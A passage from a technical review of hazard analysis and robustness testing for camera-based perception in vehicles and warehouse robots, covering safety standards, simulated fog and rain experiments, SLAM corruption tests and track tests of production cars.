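The cleaner makes the steam, so whenever there is steam in the aisle, somebody is standing in it. An analyst who overlooks this could easily rate the case too low. If someone is in the vehicle's path for 5 percent of the shift and steam fills the aisle for 4 percent, multiplying the two gives 0.2 percent, which would be E2 and would lower the result to ASIL B. That multiplication is valid only if the two conditions are independent.

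If the steam hides a laser cutter worth $400,000, the vehicle fails to brake for the same reason and may hit the cutter just as fast.

| What the steam hides | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cleaner | S3 | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |
| The laser cutter, with an operator behind it whom the impact could seriously injure | S2 | E3 | C3 | ASIL B |
| The laser cutter, with nobody near it | S0 | Not needed | Not needed | Outside the scheme |

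The same countermeasure could protect all three. If the vehicle slowed to 0.3 metres per second whenever the hose was on, it would need only about 20 centimetres to stop. With the same assumptions about contrast, it would avoid the cleaner even if visibility were one metre. But an engineer who had only the third row would have no safety requirement to base that speed limit on.

### Damage to equipment alone

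The laser cutter is excluded because ISO 26262 defines harm as only physical injury or damage to people's health, according to the definition quoted on the Korean course page *ISO 26262 용어*. ISO 12100 (2010), the general standard for machinery safety, also covers only harm to people. IEC 61508 (2010), the general standard for electronic safety systems, includes damage to property and the environment. ISO 26262 is an adaptation of IEC 61508, so its drafters narrowed the definition.

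MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, defines safety more broadly. According to Van Eikema Hommes, its definition covers death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment.

| Standard | People | Property and equipment | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Yes | No | No |
| ISO 12100 | Yes | No | No |
| IEC 61508 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
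| MIL-STD-882E | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MIL-STD-882E also rates equipment damage by its monetary loss. The third of the four severity categories in its 2012 text includes both losses between $100,000 and $1 million and injuries that cause at least one lost working day. The team would therefore give the wrecked laser cutter a severity rating and combine it with the probability of the accident. A shared scale like this keeps equipment in the assessment, but it also equates sums of money with injuries, and a company may not want to defend that comparison.

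A team that follows a standard limited to people can keep a second list for equipment, with its own scale based on repair costs and lost production. Without that list, the team may never analyse the collision with the laser cutter. Kurzidem and colleagues similarly decided that a collision between their robot arm and a driverless vehicle was not a safety hazard. A definition limited to people would also have excluded the loss of the Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, where there was nobody to injure.

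Before moving a case to the equipment list, the team should check what the damage could lead to. A collision that ruptures a gas line or throws a heavy part across the aisle can injure people far from the vehicle.

### Sensors that protect workers

IEC 61496 covers protective devices that detect people without touching them, such as light curtains and laser scanners. It requires optical devices to be tested with interfering light. Under moderate interference, the device must continue to work normally. Under stronger interference, it may stop the machine, but it must not leave the machine running with a person undetected.

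IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, covers a wider range of sensors for protecting people, including combinations of sensors. It addresses whether a sensor can still detect a person dependably under influences such as ambient light, dust and fog, within limits that the manufacturer must state. The manufacturer would therefore have to list steam either as a condition the sensor can handle or as one in which nobody may rely on it.

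A camera detector has trouble meeting such requirements because, when it has too little information to recognise anything, as in dense steam, it returns an empty list, which the brake controller treats as a clear aisle. A laser scanner will probably report an obstacle in the same steam, which reflects part of its beam, and stop the vehicle. This stop is a nuisance, but it protects the cleaner. A vehicle that relies on a camera needs a separate check on image quality that stops it when the camera can no longer be expected to find a person.

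### Pass marks for a driverless train

Three recent methods are meant to turn a list of perturbations into requirements that a team can check. Schnitzer and colleagues published theirs in December 2024. They start with known weaknesses of AI systems, which they call safety concerns, and break each one into goals specific to the machine. For each goal, they write a requirement that is either met or not met, and name the test or document that would prove it has been met. They also record the stage of development at which each concern arises, so that a team can, for example, deal with bad labels before training the network.

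Their example is the camera-based track detector of a driverless regional train, which marks every pixel that belongs to the track. For robustness, the requirement is

P(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

where Dᵢ is a set of images showing one condition, such as dust on the lens, P is the detector's score on those images, and vᵢ is the pass mark. As a score, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest intersection over union, which divides the number of pixels that the detector marked correctly by the number that belong to the track, the detector's marking, or both.

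Suppose the track covers 10,000 pixels and the detector marks 9,000, of which 8,500 are correct. The union is 10,000 + 9,000 − 8,500 = 10,500 pixels, so the score is 8,500 / 10,500 = 0.81. The detector would pass if the required score for dust were 0.80 but fail if it were 0.85.

The method accounts for risk through its pass marks, which the team is supposed to set according to how likely and how severe each condition is. Schnitzer and colleagues give no formula or values for doing this. They leave the decision to a group of safety, AI and railway experts, and list the choice of pass marks as a subject for further research.

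An average score can also hide a dangerous failure. If the detector scores 0.90 on 99 images and loses the track completely on the hundredth, its average is still 0.89. A team would need a second requirement for the worst images, or for several bad images in a row.

Real images covering every condition are scarce, so the method also uses altered ones, for example with the brightness and contrast changed to imitate different lighting. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore add two checks. The detector's average scores on real and altered images must not differ by more than a set amount, and the two kinds of image must produce similar patterns of activity inside the network. The second check is needed because the scores could be similar by coincidence for the particular images chosen.

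They say that meeting all the requirements strengthens the argument that the team has dealt with the known weaknesses, but doesn't show how likely the train is to hurt someone.

### A grid of camera conditions

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* sets out the second method. It starts from an existing list of 30 factors that can degrade a car camera. With expert help, the team keeps those that change the brightness or position of pixels and leaves out those that only delay or drop images. The paper's example table has 22 factors in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, environment, and interaction with other systems.

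Each factor has two or three states, like the grades for a lens scratch described earlier. The team forms every combination of states within a group and removes those that make no sense. This leaves 72 situations for manufacturing, 36 for ageing, 108 for use, 12 for environment and 24 for interactions, or 252 in all.

Each situation then supplies the conditions for a safety requirement. In the paper's example, the software must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away, under the conditions in a given row of the grid. The grid for use runs from an undamaged, clean and correctly mounted camera in the first row to one that is out of position after an impact, contaminated, badly obstructed and deeply scratched in the last.

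The grid is easy to audit because anyone can see which rows a team has tested, but it doesn't rank them. A common situation that could kill someone and a rare one that could cause only a needless stop each take up one row. The paper leaves choosing the most critical rows to future work. It uses expert opinions only as illustrations and doesn't test a detector.

The example would also miss the cleaner, because its environmental factors are too much or too little light at the sensor, extreme temperature, and low illumination, but not fog or steam. The underlying list also omits ghost images from reflections, which the CV-HAZOP checklist includes. Adding steam as a factor with three states would triple the number of environmental situations from 12 to 36.

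This growth leads to a common objection, that combinations multiply faster than anyone can test them. The total of 252 assumes that the groups never interact. If a scratched lens can coincide with low light and an unstable power supply, the sizes of the groups have to be multiplied:

72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 ≈ 80.6 million

At one test a second, that would take more than two and a half years. The rules that exclude impossible combinations shrank only one of the five groups, the group for use, from 144 situations to 108. In the other four, the reported size equals the full product of the states, so the rules removed nothing.

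Testers don't need to run every combination. They can require every pair of states to occur together at least once, which takes far fewer tests because a single test with 22 factors covers 231 pairs. This would find a failure caused by steam and low light together, but it could miss one that also needs a scratched lens. Simulation experiments can measure which combinations make things worse. Tracing the consequences first also reduces the number of tests, because testers can skip combinations in an aisle that people and machines never enter.

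Testing even a short list of conditions requires a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one person in 100 under a single condition, a team needs about 299 independent trials without a miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Successive images of the same crouching worker would not count as independent trials. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* considers using one detection threshold for several conditions, so that the software does not have to recognise which condition it is in. The threshold then has to pass in every condition, and the permitted error probability has to be divided by the number of conditions. With 20 conditions, the permitted error probability falls from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, and each condition needs 597 trials without a miss, or almost 12,000 in total.

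### Rating accidents and attacks together

The third method, from April 2026, also covers deliberate interference. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. It applies both to the camera software of cars that can drive without constant supervision.

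The risk assessment has six steps. The team defines the system, then lists its functions and the things an attacker might want to compromise. Next, it identifies hazards and threats. It rates the hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and the threats by impact and how feasible they are for an attacker. It then classifies the results and finally sets safety goals and decides what to do about each threat.

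Pavlitska and colleagues applied these steps to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, slow processing, decisions that nobody can explain, physically impossible outputs, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The same weakness often appears in both halves of the analysis. For example, slow processing can make a car brake too late without any attack, and an attacker could cause the same delay with flickering lights.

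Pavlitska and colleagues rated five of nine threats as high risk. Two involved unfamiliar conditions and three involved sensitivity to altered inputs, including a sticker on a vehicle that causes the network to classify the road as empty. The researchers consider the effect of impossible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, on safety relatively low, partly because a driver may be able to regain control, but they see a greater security risk because an attacker could cause such outputs on purpose.

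Three researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, and they acknowledge that they did not use incident data or consult a wider group of experts. They set aside the training process because the five weaknesses do not directly affect it, yet one of their high-risk threats is an attacker who slips manipulated images into the training data. They call this attack easy, but it would be much harder at a company that controls its own data collection.

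The method does address a problem with exposure ratings, which are of little use when an attacker chooses when to act. Steam may fill the aisle for only 4 percent of a shift, but a saboteur with a hose can wait until a colleague steps in front of the vehicle. Feasibility is a better measure for attacks because it depends on the access, skill and equipment the attacker needs. It can also change quickly if somebody publishes an easier attack.

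For cases without valid statistics, Van Eikema Hommes proposes the simpler approach of assuming a probability of 100 percent and judging by severity alone. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, already works this way. In the borrowed ISO 26262 scheme, raising the cleaner's exposure to E4 would change her case from ASIL C to ASIL D. The drawback is that every condition that could kill someone gets the same priority, however unlikely it is.

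Schnitzer and colleagues, by contrast, excluded attacks on their train's detector because the project's risk analysis had judged the likelihood of someone crafting one to be negligible. That judgment may be reasonable for one train project, but accident statistics can't confirm it before the first attack. A team that excludes attacks on these grounds should record the assumption and review it when the route, the software or public knowledge of attacks changes.

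### Conditions that nobody imagined

All these methods begin with a list written by people, who overlook things. Van Eikema Hommes points out that brainstorming and checklists depend on what the participants have experienced and can remember, which is a serious limitation for new technology. People also estimate the probabilities of rare events poorly, and a vivid description can make an event seem more likely.

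ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, based on whether they are known and whether they are safe. Engineers try to make the known unsafe scenarios safe and to discover the unknown unsafe ones. The specialists whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that nobody is likely to find all the unknown unsafe scenarios, so those that remain contribute to the risk of using the system.

Records of past accidents can help people identify hazards they might not think of in a meeting. Becker and colleagues used the categories in a US database of fatal crashes, along with two other sources, to compile 210 variables describing roads, weather and behaviour. One variable led them to consider a car that follows the vehicle ahead when lane markings are missing, while that vehicle is swerving. Another, crosswind, led them to note that a camera cannot detect wind. However, the records come mostly from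 human drivers, so they contain little about conditions that confuse only a machine.

A computer can also search for dangerous scenes without an expert suggesting them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI software that generates scene layouts and runs them in Unity-3D, a game engine. If the simulated robot breaches a safety limit, the software flags the layout as a previously unknown unsafe scenario and saves it so that engineers can repeat the test. The layouts place objects on a simple grid instead of varying the full detail of the image. This suits blocked views, clutter and narrow passages, but a search limited to object positions would miss a cleaner hidden by steam.

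Road and track tests can reveal conditions that neither experts nor a simulator anticipated. According to the specialists in Becker and colleagues' study, engineers can then simulate many variations of a newly found scenario. Monitoring after release extends the search to everyday use, but a person or sensor has to detect each near miss. If the warehouse vehicle passes within centimetres of a cleaner its camera never detected, the camera's log will show an empty aisle. A separate distance sensor that records how close the vehicle came to obstacles would reveal some of these cases.

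## Experiments in simulation

Simulation software stores the true position of every object in a scene, so engineers can find objects the vision system missed, even where a real vehicle's log would record an empty aisle. They can also change only the fog from one run to the next, which nobody can do outdoors. Recordings of real fog are also scarce. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, one public test set, Foggy Driving, has only 101 images.

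Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, who count weather among their adversarial driving scenarios, used the CARLA simulator to measure how close a car gets to a stop sign before detectors recognise it.

### One stop sign in 2,028 scenarios

In the basic scene, a car drives along a straight road towards a stop sign at a constant 30 miles per hour, in clear weather. Its camera images go to five detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. Each detector outputs a confidence score for the stop sign. The software sets any score below 0.20 to zero, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the five scores at each distance from the sign.

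The first set of experiments varied five properties of the weather and light, at three levels each. Cloud, rain and fog were at 0, 33 or 67 percent of CARLA's maximum, and the sun was in one of three compass directions at one of three heights. The sign was fully visible, slightly hidden by a parked ambulance, partly hidden by the ambulance, or hard to make out against a fire engine behind it. Testing every combination took 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios.

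The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with harsher weather and more obstacles, including a tree, bushes, a pole and a pedestrian. In some, the team changed the sign itself with graffiti, different colours and contrast, or a patch designed to mislead a neural network. The patch is an adversarial attack in the narrow sense, while the bushes and rain are adversarial conditions only in the broad sense.

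Fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the weather settings. YOLOv8's confidence fell as the fog increased, whether or not anything hid the sign, and obstacles delayed recognition further. Vassilev and colleagues write that a "significant portion" of the scenarios went well, but they give no count, so the failure rate can't be determined from their results.

### How much road the car needs

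To judge whether the detectors recognised the sign in time, the team calculated the car's stopping distance:

reaction distance = s·r / 3.6

braking distance = s² / (250·f)

stopping distance = reaction distance + braking distance

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the friction between tyres and road. The distances are in metres. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the results are:

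| Road | Friction | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.75 | 13.4 m | 12.4 m | 25.84 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.25 | 13.4 m | 37.3 m | 50.72 m |

The formula assumes that the tyres use nearly all the available grip, although the study describes the stop as comfortable. On the dry road, the car slows by about 7.2 metres per second every second, which is close to emergency braking. At a gentler 3 metres per second every second, it would need about 43 metres to stop.

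For the simulated tests, the team set the distance limit at 25.55 metres. All the distances it quotes from the simulations end in .55, so this is probably the measuring point nearest to 25.84 metres. A scenario passes if the mean confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres from the sign and stays at or above 0.75 from then on. It must stay there because software that stops detecting the sign halfway through a stop might release the brake. Vassilev and colleagues do not propose 0.75 as a universal threshold, and suggest that a lower one might be enough for a warehouse robot.

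In the basic scene, the mean passed 0.75 well before the limit and kept rising.

### An ambulance, an altered sign and fog

Three of the failures show how different the causes can be.

| Experiment | Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | High confidence reached at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear weather; a parked ambulance partly hides the sign | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| 438 | Clear weather and high sun; the sign has altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | About 8 m |
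| 842 | Altered sign, 71 percent fog, sun 10 degrees above the horizon | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

In experiment 117, a car that reacted 13.55 metres from the sign would travel 13.4 metres before its brakes came on. It would reach the sign at almost full speed and stop about 12 metres beyond it, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Approaching parked vehicles more slowly would have helped, but a restriction on driving in fog or rain would not, because the weather was perfect.

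In experiment 438, the detectors lost the sign after partly recognising it. The mean was about 0.65 at distances from 43 to 34 metres, dropped to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, rose to 0.70 at 22.55 metres and fell to 0.42 at 16.55 metres. A car that braked whenever the mean exceeded a minimum such as 0.5 would have started and stopped braking more than once. The team changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the drops.

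Experiment 842 combined an altered sign with fog and a low sun. The detectors' mean confidence stayed near zero until long after the car should have braked, but it rose a few metres earlier than it did with the altered sign in clear weather. Single runs like these are examples of failure and aren't enough to rank the conditions by danger.

### When all the detectors miss the sign

Vassilev and colleagues use the standard deviation as a rough measure of the detectors' uncertainty. *Robust AI for ADS*, a 2023 NIST slide deck, had already presented uncertainty estimates as a way to help a car make safe decisions in real time. If the detectors disagree, the car could slow down until they agree.

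This works only if at least one detector finds the sign, as some invented values show.

| Situation | Five confidences | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All find the sign | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Two find it | 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| All miss it | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| There is no sign | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation is the same whether all five detectors are right or all five are wrong. Adding the mean doesn't help, because a missed sign and an empty road produce the same mean and standard deviation. Vassilev and colleagues call a low mean with a low standard deviation an indicator of systemic failure. This indicator is useful only when the evaluator already knows that a sign is present, which isn't the case for a car on an unfamiliar road.

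Experiment 842 is an example. For most of the approach, the five detectors' confidences averaged 0.02, so their standard deviation can't have been above about 0.045. The detectors must have agreed during that time that there was no sign, and any wide disagreement came later, when the car was already too close to stop. The study nevertheless describes the disagreement as exceptionally wide over almost the whole approach.

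Detectors are likely to miss the same object when they receive the same poor image or were trained on the same photographs. A warning for such cases has to come from another source, such as a map that lists road signs or a measurement of visibility. Maps may not include temporary signs at roadworks or the fold-out signs on school buses.

### Two runs on a real road

The team also drove a test car towards a real stop sign partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. A human driver stayed in control, and the same five detectors processed the camera images.

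At 10 mph, the stopping distance is 5.84 metres. The detectors' mean confidence passed 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign and stayed high until about 12 metres. At around 10 metres it fell from 0.85 to 0.15, then recovered by 7 metres. Confidence was high at the stopping distance, but the detectors had lost the sign shortly before it. The dip lasted for three to four metres, which a car covers in less than a second at 10 mph but in 1.3 to 1.8 seconds at 5 mph, the speed to which the driver slowed. At 5 mph, tracking software would have had to retain the detection for almost two seconds to be sure of covering the whole dip.

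The result was worse at 25 mph, where the stopping distance is 19.8 metres. The mean stayed at about zero as the car went from 39 to 19 metres from the sign, and the detectors' outputs hardly differed. The mean passed 0.75 at about 13 metres. A car that started braking at that point would have stopped almost seven metres past the sign.

One run at each speed can't show that the speed caused the difference. Small changes in where the person stood could also have contributed, as could motion blur, which CARLA's cameras do not reproduce. Vassilev and colleagues describe the runs as qualitative support for the simulations. The runs show that a sudden loss of confidence and a miss by all five detectors can both happen with a real camera.

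### Weaknesses in the design

The simulated rain makes the sign harder to recognise, but the test doesn't account for the rain's effect on the tyres. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road limit of 25.55 metres in every scenario, although their own formula gives 50.72 metres for wet asphalt. If the detectors reached 0.75 in heavy rain when the car was 30 metres away and stayed above it, the scenario would pass, but on a wet road the car would stop about 21 metres beyond the sign. The reported failures in rain are therefore worse than they appear, and some of the rainy scenarios that passed may have been failures too. The study's detailed results begin at 43.55 metres, so they can't show whether the detectors would have met the 50.72-metre limit.

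The study treats light inconsistently. In two experiments from the first set, a sun altitude of −10 degrees means night. In experiment 690, from the second set, the same altitude supposedly puts the sun in front of the car and causes intense glare. A sun 10 degrees below the horizon can't shine into a camera. In CARLA's code for vehicle lights, the value labelled "before dawn" is 15 degrees above the horizon, so −10 degrees should be dark.

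The results of experiment 690 also closely resembled those of experiment 438, which used an altered sign under a high sun. In both, the mean was about 0.4 at the stopping distance and at 16.55 metres, and was steadily high only from about eight metres. The altered sign probably explains most of the failure in experiment 690, whether the scene was dark or full of glare.

The team trained all five detectors on MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, so that differences in training would not distort the comparison. A car manufacturer would add many images of roads at night and in fog, and its detector might recognise the sign much earlier. The detectors passed easily in the basic scene, so training on photographs did not prevent them from handling computer-generated images.

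The pass mark applies to the mean confidence of five detectors, so it does not correspond to the behaviour of any particular car. If four detectors report 0.9 and the fifth finds nothing, the mean is 0.72 and the scenario fails, although a car using any one of those four would have recognised the sign. The simulated car also keeps a constant speed, so the study infers an unsafe stop from the confidence values without simulating one. NIST now plans to connect its research vehicle to CARLA and evaluate whether a driving system made the best available choice, which would cover the step from detection to braking.

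Vassilev and colleagues consider the exhaustive grid a more fundamental limitation, because the number of combinations made finer steps impractical. In the first set, for example, fog jumps from 33 to 67 percent. If a detector passes at one level and fails at the next, the result doesn't show where between them it stopped working.

### Fog in metres and rain in millimetres

A fog setting of 67 percent is also hard to use outside the simulator. To decide when to stop a real vehicle, an engineer needs a visibility distance, which a weather station or roadside sensor can measure. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) added fog to CARLA images at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, using the simulator's record of the distance to the object at each pixel.

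In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) apply physical units to a wider range of conditions. They alter images from recordings of real places. They specify fog by visibility in metres, rain by intensity in millimetres per hour, and motion blur by the camera's speed and exposure time. Where an effect depends on distance, the software uses measured or estimated depth, so a far wall fades more than a near one. Like the NIST team, they use "adversarial" in the broad sense.

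These experiments concern visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which software works out a machine's position by tracking visual features from image to image while it builds a map. Ingenuity's navigation on Mars also relied on tracking features. If such software gets a warehouse vehicle's position wrong, the vehicle can hit a rack even when its detector has recognised the rack correctly.

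Hefny and colleagues tested seven SLAM systems on three collections of recordings, from a car, a drone and a handheld indoor camera. They measured error as the typical distance between the estimated and true positions along the route. The table shows how much this error grew on a street recording under the most severe settings, 200 millimetres of rain per hour and 150 specks of dirt on the lens.

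| System | Error in clear images | Rain | Dirt | Rain and dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 0.13 m | +31% | +1% | +45% |
| S3PO-GS | 1.10 m | +23% | +33% | +243% |
| GigaSLAM | 0.27 m | +189% | +2% | +283% |

For S3PO-GS, rain and dirt were tolerable separately, but together they more than tripled the error, which testing them one at a time would have missed. Combinations don't always have this effect. In the indoor recording, a cracked lens with dirt on it was hardly worse for ORB-SLAM3 than the crack alone. ORB-SLAM3 had two cameras in the street test while the other systems had one, so its lower errors are not a fair measure of its quality.

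Night with fog was the most damaging combination for ORB-SLAM3. When visibility fell from 50 metres to 20, its error rose from 0.21 metres to 30, and at a visibility of 10 metres it lost track altogether. The published results do not include night or fog alone, so they can't show how much each contributed.

To find where the failure begins, the software tests both ends of a range and then the midpoint. It keeps the half in which a pass turns into a failure, and repeats until the interval is small enough. For ORB-SLAM3 at night, with failure defined as an error above 1.5 metres, the search began with visibilities from 10 to 200 metres. After eight trials, it had narrowed the boundary to between 21 metres of visibility, where the error was 28.255 metres, and 24 metres, where it was 0.304 metres. Testing the whole range in small steps would have taken 37 trials.

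Such a boundary could become a rule that a vehicle must slow down or stop when visibility falls below, for example, 40 metres. That threshold includes a margin because the result comes from 200 images of one street. The size of error that counts as a failure also has to suit the machine, since an error of 1.5 metres would be far too large in a warehouse aisle with one metre of clearance.

The search can also miss failures because it is based on the assumption that performance only gets worse beyond the boundary. A system may fail in moderate rain but recover in heavier rain that hides different features.

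Visibility in metres depends on the contrast limit used to define it. Panwar and colleagues use the meteorologists' limit of 5 percent, while the formula in *SLAM Adversarial Lab* corresponds to 2 percent. Its 24-metre fog is therefore as dense as fog that Panwar and colleagues would label 18 metres. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* has no physical unit for darkness. It uses a neural network to turn each daytime image into a night scene, and the result may flicker from one image to the next.

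### Fixed corruptions of pixels

Tests that use physical units were a response to an older, simpler kind of test. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, frost and compression, to ordinary photographs at severity levels from 1 to 5. Anyone could easily run the same test on any image classifier, and researchers soon extended the method to other tasks.

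The severity levels have no meaning outside the test, so an engineer can't look at real fog and decide whether it is at level 3. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that fog in ImageNet-C is an algorithmic change to the image, while physical models calculate it from distance, geometry and light. A corruption that ignores distance treats near and distant workers alike, but in real fog with a visibility of 50 metres, about 79 percent of the light from a worker four metres away gets through, compared with 22 percent from a worker at 25 metres.

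The choice of severity level can also change which model looks best. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of image classifiers changed as the contrast corruption in ImageNet-C became stronger. Averaging over all levels hides this change.

### Whether simulated weather predicts real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They ran the models on both images with the ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3 and ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. If the artificial test is a good substitute, models that do well on one should do well on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

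| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The average supports using the corruptions to compare models in general, but they are much less dependable for particular hazards. A correlation of 0.349 means scores in artificial fog account for only about 12 percent of the variation in scores in real fog. Scores on images overlaid with pictures of frost predicted performance in real fog better than scores in artificial fog did. Even a high correlation shows only that models with better scores in the test tend to have better scores in real conditions, so every model could still do far worse in real snow than in the test.

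More realistic simulated weather helps in some cases, because the type of simulation can change which system looks better. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared two SLAM-type trackers based on neural networks, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, on altered versions of one street recording. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 tests with simple pixel changes, but DROID-SLAM was better in all 33 tests with effects that took depth or physical structure into account.

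They then compared combined effects, such as rain with altered contrast, with real recordings from another collection.

| Real recording | Simulated substitute | Better tracker in simulation | Better tracker in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 17.96 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.40 m |
| Winter morning | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.27 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.15 m |
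| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.51 m | DPVO, by 10.85 m |

The simulation correctly predicted the best tracker for rain and winter, but not for the evening. Thomas and colleagues point out that changing brightness and contrast does not reproduce headlights, uneven lighting, camera noise or automatic exposure. The same objection applies to simulated darkness in other studies.

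Two correct choices out of three is weak evidence, because the real recordings came from different routes. Even in clear conditions, DPVO was much better on one route and DROID-SLAM on another, so some of these results may be due to the route. The close match in the rain margins isn't evidence of accuracy either, because Thomas and colleagues warn that errors in metres are not comparable across routes and cameras.

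The trackers also failed in different ways, which matters for safety. ORB-SLAM2, an older tracker, often returned no usable path under the altered conditions, which a vehicle could treat as a signal to stop. The two neural trackers always returned a path, but under the more realistic effects it was often more than 100 metres off. Nothing in the output reveals this error, just as nothing reveals the error when five detectors all miss a sign.

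Synthetic images can look convincing and still differ measurably from real ones. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a panel of AI models to judge whether street images showed rain. The panel accepted 93.3 percent of the images to which one image generator had added rain, the same share as for real rain. A statistical comparison of image features found a gap between the edited and real images, partly because the edited images were originally taken on clear days.

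Simulated weather can be useful for training even when it is a poor guide to which model will do best in real conditions. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that answer questions about driving videos, such as whether the car stopped for a red light. MiniCPM-V 4.5 was more accurate than Cosmos-Reason2 in artificial rain, snow, fog and darkness, but less accurate in all four real conditions. After training on the artificial videos, a third model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved from 76.7 to 81.1 percent accuracy on the real ones. Some of that gain may come from practice with this style of question rather than with simulated weather.

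## Physical tests with real vehicles and sensors

Track tests use the same cameras, software and brakes that customers buy, although the rain may be sprayed from a nozzle. Testers can see whether the car actually stops, which depends on every step from capturing the scene to applying the brakes. However, these tests usually involve few runs. The NIST team simulated 2,028 scenarios but drove towards a real stop sign only twice, and even a dedicated track study may include only five runs per condition.

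### Five cars in rain, ice and snow

*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (Neumeister and Pape, 2019) describes tests of five production cars on a closed track in Ohio, run for the US Department of Transportation in March 2018 and January 2019. The cars could steer and control their own speed, but a driver had to watch the road at all times. The team sprayed water across the track, put ice and snow on the sensors, and drove towards a low sun.

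All the cars kept to their lanes on straight, dry roads and in light rain, and all did worse in heavy or sustained rain. A later summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022), reports that some cars mistook the falling water for an object and braked, sometimes very hard, while others lost track of the vehicle ahead and sped up. The cars usually corrected either error quickly. A single entry for "rain" in a hazard list therefore needs at least two consequences, a needless stop and a missed vehicle.

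No car could keep its lane with any ice over the camera. With ice on the radar, only one car could still follow another vehicle, and only at low speed with a clear camera. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, rain and ice also affected the systems that combined radar and cameras, but less consistently than they affected the vision-only system. This comparison is weak evidence about radar itself, because the cars also differed in software and in how readily they handed control back to the driver.

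Surprisingly, several cars kept their lanes better on wet roads, perhaps because the markings stood out more against darker asphalt, and full snow cover caused less trouble than patchy snow. In low sun on a curve, the cars switched off automated steering and prompted the driver to take over about half the time. This is safer than steering on a wrong estimate, provided the driver is paying attention.

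### Water on the windscreen

For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), researchers at the American Automobile Association (AAA) simulated rain with a nozzle that sprayed one litre of water a minute over the windscreen, in front of the camera. With the wipers on, they drove towards a soft dummy car standing in the lane and did not brake. They planned four runs at each speed, with and without water, but stopped after two if both ended in significant impacts.

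They tested four models but dropped one from the braking results after finding that its emergency braking used only radar. The other three collided with the dummy in these runs:

| Car (2020 model) | 25 mph, no water | 25 mph, water | 35 mph, no water | 35 mph, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
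| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

AAA reports collision rates in simulated rain of 17 percent at 25 mph and 33 percent at 35 mph. The 17 percent figure is based on two collisions in 12 planned runs, but the team carried out only ten, so the rate was 20 percent. Euronews (2021) reported that no car crashed under ideal conditions, which is true only at 25 mph. In the 35 mph runs without simulated rain, the Buick touched the dummy twice, at impact speeds of 4.5 mph or less.

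The averages also don't show how much the results differed between cars. In simulated rain, the RAV4 caused five of the six collisions, while the Hyundai had none and the Buick did slightly better than in the dry. A buyer or fleet manager therefore needs the result for a particular model rather than the average of the three.

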